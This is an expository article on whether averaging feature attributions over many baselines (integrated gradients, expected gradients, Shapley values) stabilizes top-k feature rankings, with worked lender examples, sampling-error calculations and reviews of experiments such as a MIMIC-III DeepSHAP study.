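# Does averaging attributions over many baselines stabilize the top-ranked features?

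## Baselines, averaged attributions and three kinds of instability

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, and returns a score for each feature of that input: each pixel of an image, say, or each column in a row of a table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define the score as a measure of how much the feature's value contributed to the prediction. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, a negative one that it pushed the output down. Readers usually look at the few largest scores, so much of the practical weight of an explanation rests on its top-k set, the k features with the largest scores regardless of their order. (One can rank by signed score or by absolute size. The two differ only when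 some scores are negative.)

Many attribution methods need a baseline, a second input to compare with the one being explained. Different baselines can put different features at the top, so a popular remedy is to average the scores over many baselines. Whether averaging makes the top-k set stable depends on which of at least three meanings of "stable" is intended.

An invented example helps distinguish them. A lender's model multiplies an applicant's income (in tens of thousands of dollars) by the number of years in the current job, then adds savings (in thousands). An applicant with an income of 5, four years in the job and savings of 10 gets a score of 5 × 4 + 10 = 30. Savings seem to account for 10 of the 30, but the other 20 come from multiplying income by years in the job, and there is no obvious way to divide that 20 between the two. Wang and colleagues point out that, in general, there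 are as many unknown attribution scores as features but only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to it.

Even the 10 for savings assumes a comparison with somebody who has no savings. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) say a baseline is needed because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline input represents the absence of the cause.

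The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, needs no baseline, but it can give zero credit to a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Neural networks often flatten out in this way.

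### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The number α marks the position on the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. For the lender's applicant and a baseline of all zeros, the imaginary applicant at position α has an income of 5α and 4α years in the job. The gradient with respect to income is the number of years, 4α, which averages 2 over the line. Multiplying this average by the income difference of 5 gives 10 for income. The same steps give 10 each for years in the job and savings.

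These scores add up to 30 because integrated gradients satisfy what Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, meaning that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent, and they advise adding steps if the scores do not add up.

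"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends choosing a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. The attribution scores then sum to roughly the output being explained, so one can read them without thinking about the baseline. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget that the scores are still relative to that baseline.

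If a feature has the same value in the input as in the baseline, the factor in front of the integral, x_i − x′_i, is zero, and so is the score, however steep the gradient. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, which an image classifier recognizes with high confidence even though the map of scores leaves out the black parts of the whale. The article also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, who would be in mortal danger, but whose blood sugar reading would get no importance with an all-zero baseline. In one sense the method is working as intended, because a missing feature should score zero, but here 0 represents both a missing feature and an actual measurement of 0.

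### Shapley values and averages over a distribution

A second family of methods starts from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are features. One begins at the baseline, switches the features one at a time to their values in the input, and credits each feature with the change in output at its switch. The credit can depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with one baseline Baseline Shapley. Let N be the set of features and let v(S) be the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

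$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

For the lender's applicant and the all-zero baseline, switching income first adds nothing because the number of years is still 0, but switching it after the years adds 20. The average is 10, the same as with integrated gradients. The scores also sum to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature that equals its baseline value also scores zero, since switching it changes nothing.

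Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of two variables, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign all the attribution to the first variable, because it is smaller along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each variable. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The difference matters little for averaging, because both methods extend to many baselines in the same way.

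That extension replaces the single baseline by a baseline distribution, a probability distribution from which one draws baselines, often simply the rows of the training data. Sundararajan and Najmi define Random Baseline Shapley as the expected Baseline Shapley score when the baseline is a random draw from the distribution. The counterpart for integrated gradients is expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced partly to get rid of the black-pixel problem and of what they saw as an arbitrary choice of baseline. With D for the distribution, the score is

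$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The formula contains two averages, one over baselines and one over positions on the line, and Erion and colleagues estimate both at once:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the training data and a position α uniformly between 0 and 1, and repeat this many times.
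2. For each pair, compute the expression inside the brackets.
3. Take the mean over all the pairs.

Each draw takes one gradient computation, while a full integral takes dozens or hundreds for each baseline, but individual draws are noisy. With the all-zero baseline, a single draw gives the applicant's income a score of 20α, which can be anything from 0 to 20 and averages 10. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accordingly reports that expected gradients approach completeness more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples.

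The number of draws people use depends on the purpose. Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for use during training, where they penalize a network for undesirable attributions. One draw per example at each training step was enough there because the errors average out over many examples. This doesn't show that one draw, or a handful, is enough to explain a single prediction. They used 100 samples for the maps in their own figures, and the expected gradients function in SHAP, a widely used software library, uses 200 by default.

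Three other names from the same family appear in the experimental literature. GradientSHAP is the usual software name for expected gradients, though Captum's *attribution algorithms* describes a variant that also adds random noise to the input being explained. DeepSHAP averages over a set of background inputs but replaces the gradients with the rules of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through a network's layers. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for mixtures of input and background values and takes the Shapley values from the coefficients.

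### The mean of many comparisons

Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the Shapley attribution for a baseline distribution is exactly the mean of the attributions for the individual baselines, weighted by their probabilities. Everything else here depends on this result. With a distribution, the value v(S) of a set of features S is the mean of its values under the individual baselines. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of such values with fixed weights, so it is also the mean of the Shapley values for the individual baselines. The same holds for expected gradients because Erion and colleagues define them as the mean of integrated gradients over the baselines.

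Averaging preserves completeness in the same way. The attributions for a single baseline x′ sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the averaged attributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline distribution. That average need not equal the model's output for any actual input.

This result does not cover SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee (2017) first defined them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They fill in the absent features from their distribution conditional on the features present. The comparison inputs therefore change with every set S, so there is no fixed population of baselines to average over. Lundberg and Lee then simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, and this simplified version coincides with Random Baseline Shapley.

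They then simplify again, noting that if the model is also linear, one can put the average input into the model directly instead of averaging outputs. This is correct for a linear model with weights w, because the score against one baseline is w_i(x_i − x′_i), and its mean over baselines is w_i(x_i − E[x′_i]), which is also the score against the average baseline. For other models, the two scores generally differ.

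The lender's model is not linear because it contains a product. Suppose the baseline distribution gives equal probability to two past applicants. One is a low earner with an income of 1, four years in the job and savings of 3. The other is a newcomer with an income of 5, two years in the job and savings of 2. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same value for every entry in this table.

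| Comparison | Income | Years in job | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Low earner | 16 | 0 | 7 | 23 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Mean of the scores, half low earners and half newcomers | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| One average applicant (3, 3, 2.5) as the baseline | 7 | 4 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| Mean of the scores, one low earner to three newcomers | 4 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 19.25 |

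The averaged attribution ranks income first, but savings rank first when the average applicant is the only baseline. Neither result is a poor estimate of the other, because they explain different gaps. The averaged attribution explains the gap between 30 and the average prediction of 9.5. The single-baseline attribution explains the gap between 30 and 11.5, the model's output for a hypothetical average applicant.

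This distinction is easy to miss in practice. Lundberg and Lee's original DeepSHAP used the average input as its reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) treats this as a problem and uses a background distribution instead. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation still suggests giving KernelSHAP either a single reference value or a few cluster centres that summarize the data. A user who supplies the column means as the single reference value has computed a single-baseline attribution, even if the chart is labelled as something else.

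### Three things that go by the name of instability

Sampling noise is the variation that arises only because the estimate uses finitely many baselines. The limit ranking for the half-and-half distribution, which the averaged attribution would reach with unlimited draws, is income, then savings, then years in the job. With five draws, an analyst will often see a different ranking. Income comes first if three or more of the five are low earners (50 percent), savings if exactly two are (31 percent), and years in the job if fewer than two are (19 percent). With a thousand draws, income comes first about 97 percent of the time. How quickly a real ranking settles depends heavily on how close the competing scores are, and here income leads savings by only 8 to 7.5.

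A completeness check can easily miss this kind of error. With two low earners and three newcomers, the estimated scores are 6.4 for income, 6 for years and 7.6 for savings. They sum to 20, only about 2 percent below the correct total of 20.5, but savings is wrongly ranked first.

Disagreement between individual baselines is different from sampling noise. Income is the most important feature when the baseline is the low earner, but it scores zero when the baseline is the newcomer. Both scores are exact, and more computation would not reconcile them, because they account for different gaps in output. The width of Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals for averaged attributions is proportional to the standard deviation of the single-baseline scores divided by the square root of the number of baselines. Adding baselines therefore narrows the interval, but the standard deviation only settles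 down to its true value. For income that value is 8, which is large relative to the mean, also 8.

The third kind of instability appears when the baseline distribution changes. If the past applicants include one low earner for every three newcomers, the limit ranking becomes savings, years in the job, income. The model, the applicant and the scores from each single comparison are the same as before, and only the weights have changed. Savings now rank first, although they don't rank first against either kind of past applicant alone. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises this point as a doubt about averaging itself, because the user must now choose a distribution instead of a baseline and may have "simply postponed the problem". How much realistic choices of distribution change the top features is an empirical question.

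More samples remove only the sampling noise. They bring the estimate closer to the limit ranking of the analyst's chosen distribution, but don't change how much its baselines disagree or how much the ranking depends on the choice of distribution. These two other kinds of instability are connected. If every baseline puts the same k features on top by signed score, then every weighted average of their attributions does too, and choosing a different distribution over those baselines cannot change the top-k set. This guarantee fails for absolute scores, because a feature with strongly positive scores against some baselines and strongly negative scores against others can average to nearly zero.

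A common way to check an explanation is to rerun the estimator with a new random seed and see whether the same features rank highest. With the half-and-half distribution and a thousand draws, the lender's analyst would nearly always see income ranked first in both runs. A colleague using the other mix of past applicants would see savings ranked first almost as reliably if she drew enough applicants.

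## What sampling theory predicts about the top-k set

An averaged attribution is a sample mean, so its standard error shrinks as the number of baselines grows. If one feature's score has standard deviation σ across baselines, its average over n baselines drawn independently from one distribution has a standard error of σ/√n. This is the typical distance between the averaged score and the score that unlimited baselines would give. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many baselines.

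The documentation for SHAP's deep-network explainer gives a different rate, with a variance that "scales by roughly 1/sqrt(N)" for N background samples, but that is the rate of the standard error. Taken literally, it would mean that cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many baselines, when it takes only 100 times as many. The same passage describes 100 samples as good and 1000 as very good, and that increase reduces the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. But this advice concerns the accuracy of expected values, while a ranking depends on the differences between scores, which can be much smaller than the scores themselves.

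The 1/n law also assumes independent draws. Methods that select baselines deliberately, such as kernel thinning, can improve on it.

### The gap at the boundary

Suppose feature a has the kth largest limit score and feature b comes next. The difference between their limit scores is the boundary gap, Δ. For each baseline, subtract b's score from a's, and call the standard deviation of these differences σ_D. Over n baselines, the average difference has mean Δ and standard error σ_D/√n. By the central limit theorem it is roughly normal for large n, so the two features appear in the wrong order with probability

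$$P(\text{swap}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_D}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing here, because only the ratio of the gap to the spread matters.

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the risk of a swap is as follows.

| Baselines | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
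| 25 | 31% | 40% |
| 100 | 16% | 31% |
| 400 | 2% | 16% |
| 1,600 | below 0.01% | 2% |

Solving the formula for n gives n = (zσ_D/Δ)², where z is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk. A gap of 0.05 then requires about 271 baselines, and half that gap requires four times as many, or about 1,083.

The lender's model from the earlier example is a harder case than either column. Income's attribution is 9 points higher than savings' against the low earner and 8 points lower against the newcomer. With equal numbers of each baseline, the mean gap is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 8.5, or 17 times the gap. Reducing the risk of ranking the two features in the wrong order to 5 percent takes about 782 baselines.

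The separate spreads of the two features don't determine σ_D, because both scores come from the same baselines and may be correlated. If the scores rise and fall together, much of the noise cancels in the difference. For two features that each have a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.05 requires about 542 baselines if their scores are uncorrelated, but only 55 if the correlation is 0.9. Negative correlation, as between the lender's income and savings, increases the number required. An analyst who has kept the score for every baseline can estimate σ_D directly from the differences.

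The calculation is optimistic in two respects. The top-k set is correct only if each of its k members ranks above every feature outside it, so an error is more likely when many features are near the boundary than when only a single pair is. The normal approximation can also fail badly when a few unusual baselines have very large effects. If one baseline in a thousand has such an effect, a sample of 100 will contain none about 90 percent of the time, and the spread in those samples will greatly underestimate the true spread.

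### Near-ties in pixel rankings

An image has tens of thousands of features, many with almost equal scores. Suppose 50,000 pixels have limit scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The gap between the pixels ranked 5,000 and 5,001 is 0.00002, or one five-hundredth of the standard error, so their estimated order is nearly random. If the errors are independent, reducing the risk of a swap between these two pixels to 5 percent would take more than a million times as many baselines. If their limit scores are exactly equal, no number of baselines would make their order stable.

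Most of the top 5,000 pixels are far from the boundary. There are 500 pixels within one standard error above it and another 500 within one standard error below. Under the normal approximation, about 0.4 times 500, or 200 pixels, wrongly drop out of the top 5,000, and 200 others take their places. The Jaccard index, which is the number of pixels in both the true and estimated sets divided by the number in at least one of them, is then 4,800/5,200, or 0.92. Quadrupling the number of baselines halves the number of misplaced pixels and raises the index to 0.96.

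So a pixel ranking can be reasonably stable when measured by overlap and still almost never reproduce exactly the same top-k set. Real attribution maps are less regular than this invented example. Often a few pixels have large scores and a great many have scores near zero, and the errors of neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated. Even so, how many baselines are enough depends on whether the goal is the exact set or a large overlap.

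The top-k set can stabilize before the order within it does. Suppose the four largest limit scores are 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.20, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each difference. Separating the third feature from the fourth with a 5 percent risk of error takes about 9 baselines, though the normal approximation is only a rough guide for so small a number. Putting the first two in the right order with the same risk takes about 6,764. An analyst who only wants to know which three features matter most can therefore stop long before their ranking has settled. If there were instead a clear leader and a tie between second and third place, first place would be secure while the top-2 set was still changing.

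### More baselines or more points on the path

Expected gradients have a second source of noise, because each draw also picks a random position on the line from the baseline to the input. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single draw splits into B + W. B is the variance between baselines of the exact integrated-gradients scores, and W is the average variance along the path from a given baseline. If an analyst draws n baselines and m random path points for each, N = nm gradient computations in all, the variance of the estimate is

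$$\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}=\frac{mB+W}{N}.$$

For a fixed N this is smallest at m = 1, because extra points on a path reduce only W, while a new baseline with its own random point reduces both. Erion and colleagues pair each baseline with one path point, so their method is also the most efficient choice for explaining a single prediction if gradient computations take up most of the compute and baselines are plentiful.

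Suppose half the lender's baselines are all-zero applicants and half are newcomers. The exact scores for income are 10 and 0, respectively, so B is 25. A single draw on the path from the all-zero applicant has a variance of about 33, and every draw on the path from the newcomer is 0, so W is about 17. With 100 gradient computations, the standard error is 0.65 for 100 baselines with one point each (m = 1) and 1.63 for ten baselines with ten points each.

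Many programs replace the random points with a fixed grid of m steps for each baseline, which removes W and makes the variance mB/N. This is lower than the variance with one random point per baseline only if W is more than (m − 1) times B. At 20 steps, the bottom of the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients, the variation along the path would have to be more than 19 times the variation between baselines. A very short grid can do better. In the lender's model, the gradient changes linearly along the path, so the midpoint alone gives the exact integral, and 100 baselines with one midpoint each have a standard error of 0.5.

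In a neural network, the gradient may jump several times along the path, and a grid with few points then introduces its own approximation error. Adding baselines doesn't reduce this error, and it doesn't appear as variation between runs. Checking completeness separately for each baseline will often reveal it.

If only 50 relevant baselines exist, averaging over all of them equally leaves no sampling noise from the choice of baselines, relative to that fixed group. Any further computation should then go into the paths.

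### Confidence intervals from the individual scores

In practice σ is unknown, but it can be estimated from the scores against individual baselines. Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals extend 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the averaged score, for about 95 percent confidence. The intervals take almost no extra computation, because the program has already computed the individual scores.

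The method also works when the program can only approximate each Shapley value. If every draw combines a new baseline with an independent random set of feature orders, and the approximation is right on average, the spread of the scores reflects the noise from both the baselines and the feature orders. The same reasoning applies to expected gradients with one random path point per baseline, where the spread of the draws already includes B + W.

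One of their examples is a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. With 100 baselines, the interval ran from −36 to 15 for the hour of the day and from −1 to 12 for whether it was a working day. With the full test set as baselines, the intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. Narrowing an interval to a tenth of its width takes about a hundred times as many baselines, so 100 was far too few to rank the hour in this model. The estimates from the data distribution were 47 for temperature, 7 for humidity, 3 for the hour, 2 for the season and 1 for the working day, with 95 percent margins between 0.4 for humidity and 2.5 for the hour. Temperature and humidity are safely the top two, but the hour's margin is too wide to settle which feature is third.

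The season and the hour also show why a separate confidence interval for each feature is awkward for ranking features. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the order is uncertain, because the two scores may be strongly correlated, and the uncertainty in their order depends on the standard error of their difference. With many features, some intervals will also miss the true scores by chance, on average one in twenty at the 95 percent level.

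### Absolute values favour noisy features

Analysts often rank features by absolute score, so that a strong negative contribution counts as much as a strong positive one. This introduces a bias. If a feature's limit score is zero and its estimate is roughly normal with standard error s, the expected absolute value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{\phi}| = s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,s .$$

When features are ranked by absolute score, positive and negative errors both push a feature with a limit score of zero up the ranking. If its standard error is 0.1, its expected absolute score is 0.08. Suppose it competes with a feature that has a score of 0.05 and hardly any noise. The noisy feature ranks higher about 62 percent of the time by absolute score, compared with about 31 percent by signed score. Using sixteen times as many baselines reduces the 62 percent to about 5 percent.

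The bias favours features with large positive scores against some baselines and large negative scores against others. It does not favour features that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly prove that an ignored feature scores exactly zero whatever the baseline distribution, so its estimate has no sampling noise. In the bicycle example, the estimate for the hour from 100 baselines was −10, but its score in the larger calculation was +3. By absolute value, the estimate of −10 would put the hour above humidity, which scored 7 in the larger calculation.

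The problem grows with the number of features. If 1,000 independent features have limit scores of zero and equal standard errors, the largest absolute estimate will typically exceed three standard errors. An analyst who looks only at the top of the list therefore sees the features whose errors are likely to be largest.

### Tests that certify a top-k set

A formal test has to account for the fact that features reach the observed top k partly by chance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) does this by comparing each feature in the observed top k with each feature outside it. For each pair, it calculates how likely a lead at least that large would be if the top-k feature's true score were no higher, given that it came out ahead in the sample. The procedure certifies the set at error level α only if every comparison passes, so, unlike older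 methods, it doesn't need a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows.

When the runner-up is the hardest competitor to rule out, the test reduces to a familiar one. The procedure certifies a ahead of b if

$$\frac{\hat{\phi}_a-\hat{\phi}_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_a+s_b^2/n_b}} > z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where s_a and s_b are the standard deviations of single draws and n_a and n_b are the numbers of draws. Solving this for a common sample size gives the same inverse-square dependence on the gap as before.

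Certifying the order of two features takes more draws than estimating it correctly. At α = 0.1, the test's threshold is 1.645. With the earlier gap of 0.05 and standard deviation of 0.5, 271 draws give the correct order 95 percent of the time, but the test certifies it only about half the time. Raising that to 90 percent takes about 857 draws. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is wrong.

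Goldwasser and Hooker first applied the tests to finished explanations. They trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features, chose 30 inputs from each dataset, and ran two Shapley estimators 50 times on every input. The estimators were KernelSHAP and Shapley Sampling, which averages a feature's contribution over random subsets of the other features. They ranked features by absolute score and treated the most frequent result as the truth. Every input's error rate was at most α in all 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, error level and type of certificate.

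These rates show that the certificates are trustworthy, but a run that certified nothing counted as free of error, so the rates don't show that certificates are easy to get. For more than a quarter of the inputs in the German Credit data, the tests could not confirm even the first-ranked feature at α = 0.05, although each of these runs used over 2,000 sampled subsets. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, and it rose to two at α = 0.2.

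#### Sampling until the set is certain

Continuing to sample until an ordinary test passes inflates the error rate, because each look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that deal with this problem in different ways.

SPRT-SHAP gets its scores from KernelSHAP, keeps all its samples, and applies Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The test compares the likelihood of the data if the observed leader is truly ahead with the likelihood if it is not. Sampling stops when the ratio passes a threshold set high enough to allow for checking the data repeatedly. With α = 0.1 and the other settings used in the experiments, that threshold is 8.

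StableSHAP uses Shapley Sampling, which estimates each feature's Shapley value separately. When a comparison between two features fails, the algorithm estimates how many draws they would need, discards their old draws and takes new ones. The other features keep their draws. In one explanation from the Adult Census data, the top-ranked feature, marital status, needed only the initial 100 draws because it led by a wide margin. Ordinary Shapley Sampling, given the same total number of draws spread evenly over the features, made more ranking errors and often exceeded the chosen error level.

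Chen et al. (2025), in *Top-$k$ Feature Importance Ranking*, likewise concentrate computation on promising features by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. This kind of saving is mostly unavailable for expected gradients, because one gradient computation scores every feature, including those whose rank is already clear. Goldwasser and Hooker make the same point about KernelSHAP, which is why they use the sequential test there.

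The experiments with the two algorithms covered the top two and top five features, at error levels of 10 and 20 percent. StableSHAP's highest observed error rates were exactly 10 and 20 percent, and SPRT-SHAP's never exceeded 8 percent. But SPRT-SHAP often ran out of samples. It failed to certify the order of the top five with reasonable frequency in nine of ten combinations of dataset and error level, and on the breast cancer gene data (BRCA) it failed even for the top two. It did certify the top-five set on all five datasets, as one would expect if the set stabilizes before its order.

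These error rates come from a favourable selection of inputs, because Goldwasser and Hooker kept only those for which an algorithm reached a certificate in at least 90 percent of runs. Inputs with near-ties are the ones likely to drop out. StableSHAP could use up to 10,000 draws per feature, and SPRT-SHAP up to 50,000 in total.

The argument for StableSHAP also has a gap. Discarding the old draws makes each new test independent of the last, but repeating the test still raises the overall chance of a false certificate. For two exactly tied features, two attempts at the 10 percent level would produce a false certificate up to 19 percent of the time. The cap on draws restricts the number of attempts, and the observed rates stayed within the limits, so the problem may be small in practice.

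When pixels are nearly tied, finding the exact top-k set may be the wrong goal. Goldwasser and Hooker criticize an earlier algorithm by Kariyappa and colleagues because it guarantees only an approximate answer, in which a wrong feature may enter if its score is within a chosen tolerance of the true top k. Someone choosing which genes to study in a laboratory may object to such errors, but they matter very little to someone looking at a heat map of 50,000 pixels.

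#### Which randomness the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns the random draws inside the estimator. In their experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker estimated the model's output for each subset of features by averaging over 10 random draws of the absent features. As they describe the procedure, the variation between scores reflects both the random subsets and these background draws. It does not reflect the choice of background dataset, the choice of distribution, or the effects of retraining the model.

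This matters for software that takes a fixed background sample. Suppose that in every run the lender's analyst reuses the earlier sample of two low earners and three newcomers, which wrongly ranks savings first. With only three features, the program can compute the scores exactly, so every rerun gives the same ranking. A test that looks only at variation between reruns would therefore certify the ranking at any error level, even though it is correct only for the five baselines and not for the population they came from. Detecting the problem requires measuring how attributions vary between the individual baselines, as Merrick and Taly's intervals do.

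The tests also assume that the errors of different features are independent. This holds for Shapley Sampling, which draws separate subsets for each feature, but not for KernelSHAP. Goldwasser and Hooker still found that the tests' error rates stayed within bounds for KernelSHAP. Averaging over shared baselines can create much stronger correlations. In the lender's example, the income and savings scores are perfectly negatively correlated, and treating them as independent would put the standard deviation of their difference at 8.0 instead of 8.5. Goldwasser and Hooker looked for a version of the test that allows for correlation, but found that it required an assumption at least as doubtful as independence. For any single pair of features, working directly with the differences between their scores avoids the problem.

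### k-stability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a descriptive measure instead of a test. They run an attribution method many times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score over the runs. For two features with densities p and q, they then compute the distance

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

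which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number such that all pairs among the top k features are at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the distance is d = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ). A distance of 0.9 therefore requires means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the two scores vary independently, they swap order in about 3 percent of runs at that distance. Here σ is the spread between whole runs, so it shrinks when each run uses more samples. k-stability therefore describes a method at particular settings.

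In synthetic experiments by Conti and colleagues, k-stability fell when they added features but kept the range of true importances fixed, which fits the account of near-ties above. They also define a version of k-stability for sets, which requires separation only between features inside the set and features outside it. They tried this version on LIME, a method that fits a simple model to random variations of the input. On a customer-churn dataset, the top six features formed a separable set for about 60 percent of inputs, but the top four did so for only about 30 percent. A larger set can thus be more stable than a smaller one if the smaller set's cutoff falls within a cluster of similar scores.

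The measure can mislead in two ways. A method that gives each feature a different arbitrary score, and returns the same scores every time, gets a perfect result. Two features with equal mean scores, either of which is equally likely to rank higher, can also look well separated if one is much noisier than the other, because a narrow peak and a wide, flat curve overlap very little. By the formula Conti and colleagues derive for this case, the distance reaches 0.9 when one standard deviation is about 11 times the other.

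On two of the four real datasets, churn and diabetes, SHAP's scores were almost identical in all 50 runs, so every pair of neighbouring features had a distance of 1. Conti and colleagues kept the background dataset the same throughout.

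## Experiments that vary the number of baselines

Measuring the noise from the choice of baselines requires drawing new baselines for each run. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, did this for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used 44,918 admissions, 3,958 of which ended in death, from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. They trained a three-layer neural network on 70 percent of the admissions and explained its predictions for the remaining 13,476.

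The explanations came from DeepSHAP, the method behind SHAP's explainer for deep networks. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 baselines, Yuan and colleagues drew 100 random sets of baselines from the training data and explained every prediction with each set. They examined how much the scores and the ranking of the variables varied across the 100 sets.

### How fast the scores settle

For each patient and variable, Yuan and colleagues computed the variance of the absolute score over the redraws, then summed these variances over all patients. The table gives the sums for three of the variables and the total for all 21.

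| Variable | 100 baselines | 500 baselines | 1,000 baselines | Variance at 100 divided by variance at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 | 13.7 |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 | 5.1 |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 6.54 | 2.65 | 22.7 |
| All 21 variables | 1,657 | 256 | 130 | 12.8 |

Under the 1/n law, the last column should be about 10 throughout. The total fell somewhat faster, but nearly all of the extra drop came between 100 and 500 baselines. From 500 to 1,000, the total fell by a factor of 1.98, almost exactly the predicted 2. A few unusual sets of 100 baselines could explain the extra drop. Each variance is estimated from only 100 redraws, so its error would be about 14 percent even if the scores were normally distributed. Summing over patients and variables does little to reduce this error, because they all share the same sets of baselines.

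Taking absolute values can make the variance appear to fall more slowly than it does. If a score is mostly noise around zero, its absolute value varies less than the score, so the variance at 100 baselines is too low. This may be why the variance for heart rate fell by only a factor of 5.

Dividing the totals by the number of patients gives a typical standard deviation for one patient's age score of about 0.11 with 100 baselines and 0.03 with 1,000. An error of 0.11 is large because the model's output is a probability between 0 and 1.

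### How fast the top of the ranking settles

Yuan and colleagues ranked each variable by the sum of its absolute scores over all patients. They divided each ranking into quartiles and used two measures to compare all 4,950 pairs of redraws at each background size.

The first is the Jaccard index of the two sets of variables in a quartile, which ignores order. The second adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation, by treating a ranking as a sentence whose words are the variables. It takes the share of neighbouring pairs in one ranking's quartile that also appear, in the same order, in the other's, and raises this share to the power of one quarter. This measure is strict, since swapping the second and third of five variables leaves only one of the four neighbouring pairs matching.

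Jaccard values are hard to interpret directly, so the last column below converts them into the percentage of pairs of redraws whose top quartiles differ. The conversion assumes that the top quartile has five of the 21 variables, though it could have six, and that two redraws never differ by more than one of them. Two different top quartiles then have a Jaccard index of 4/6, so each percentage point of disagreeing pairs lowers the average by a third of a point.

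| Baselines | Top-quartile BLEU | Top-quartile Jaccard | Pairs of redraws with different top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.478 | 0.903 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.521 | 0.917 | 25% |
| 300 | 0.574 | 0.930 | 21% |
| 400 | 0.605 | 0.930 | 21% |
| 500 | 0.594 | 0.934 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.657 | 0.936 | 19% |

If the quartile contained six variables, the percentages would be 34 at 100 baselines and 22 at 1,000. Either way, increasing the number of baselines from 300 to 1,000 brought very little further improvement.

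This improvement is surprisingly slow. If redraws produce only two different top-five sets, 29 percent of pairs disagreeing means that about 18 percent of redraws give the less common set. For two features with a fixed gap between them and normal noise, going from 100 to 1,000 baselines should reduce that 18 percent to about 0.2 percent, but the Jaccard index at 1,000 baselines implies about 11 percent. One possible reason is that the gap was not fixed. Noise inflates the absolute scores of noisy variables, so the importances change as baselines are added, and two variables that look well separated at 100 baselines may be close together at 1,000.

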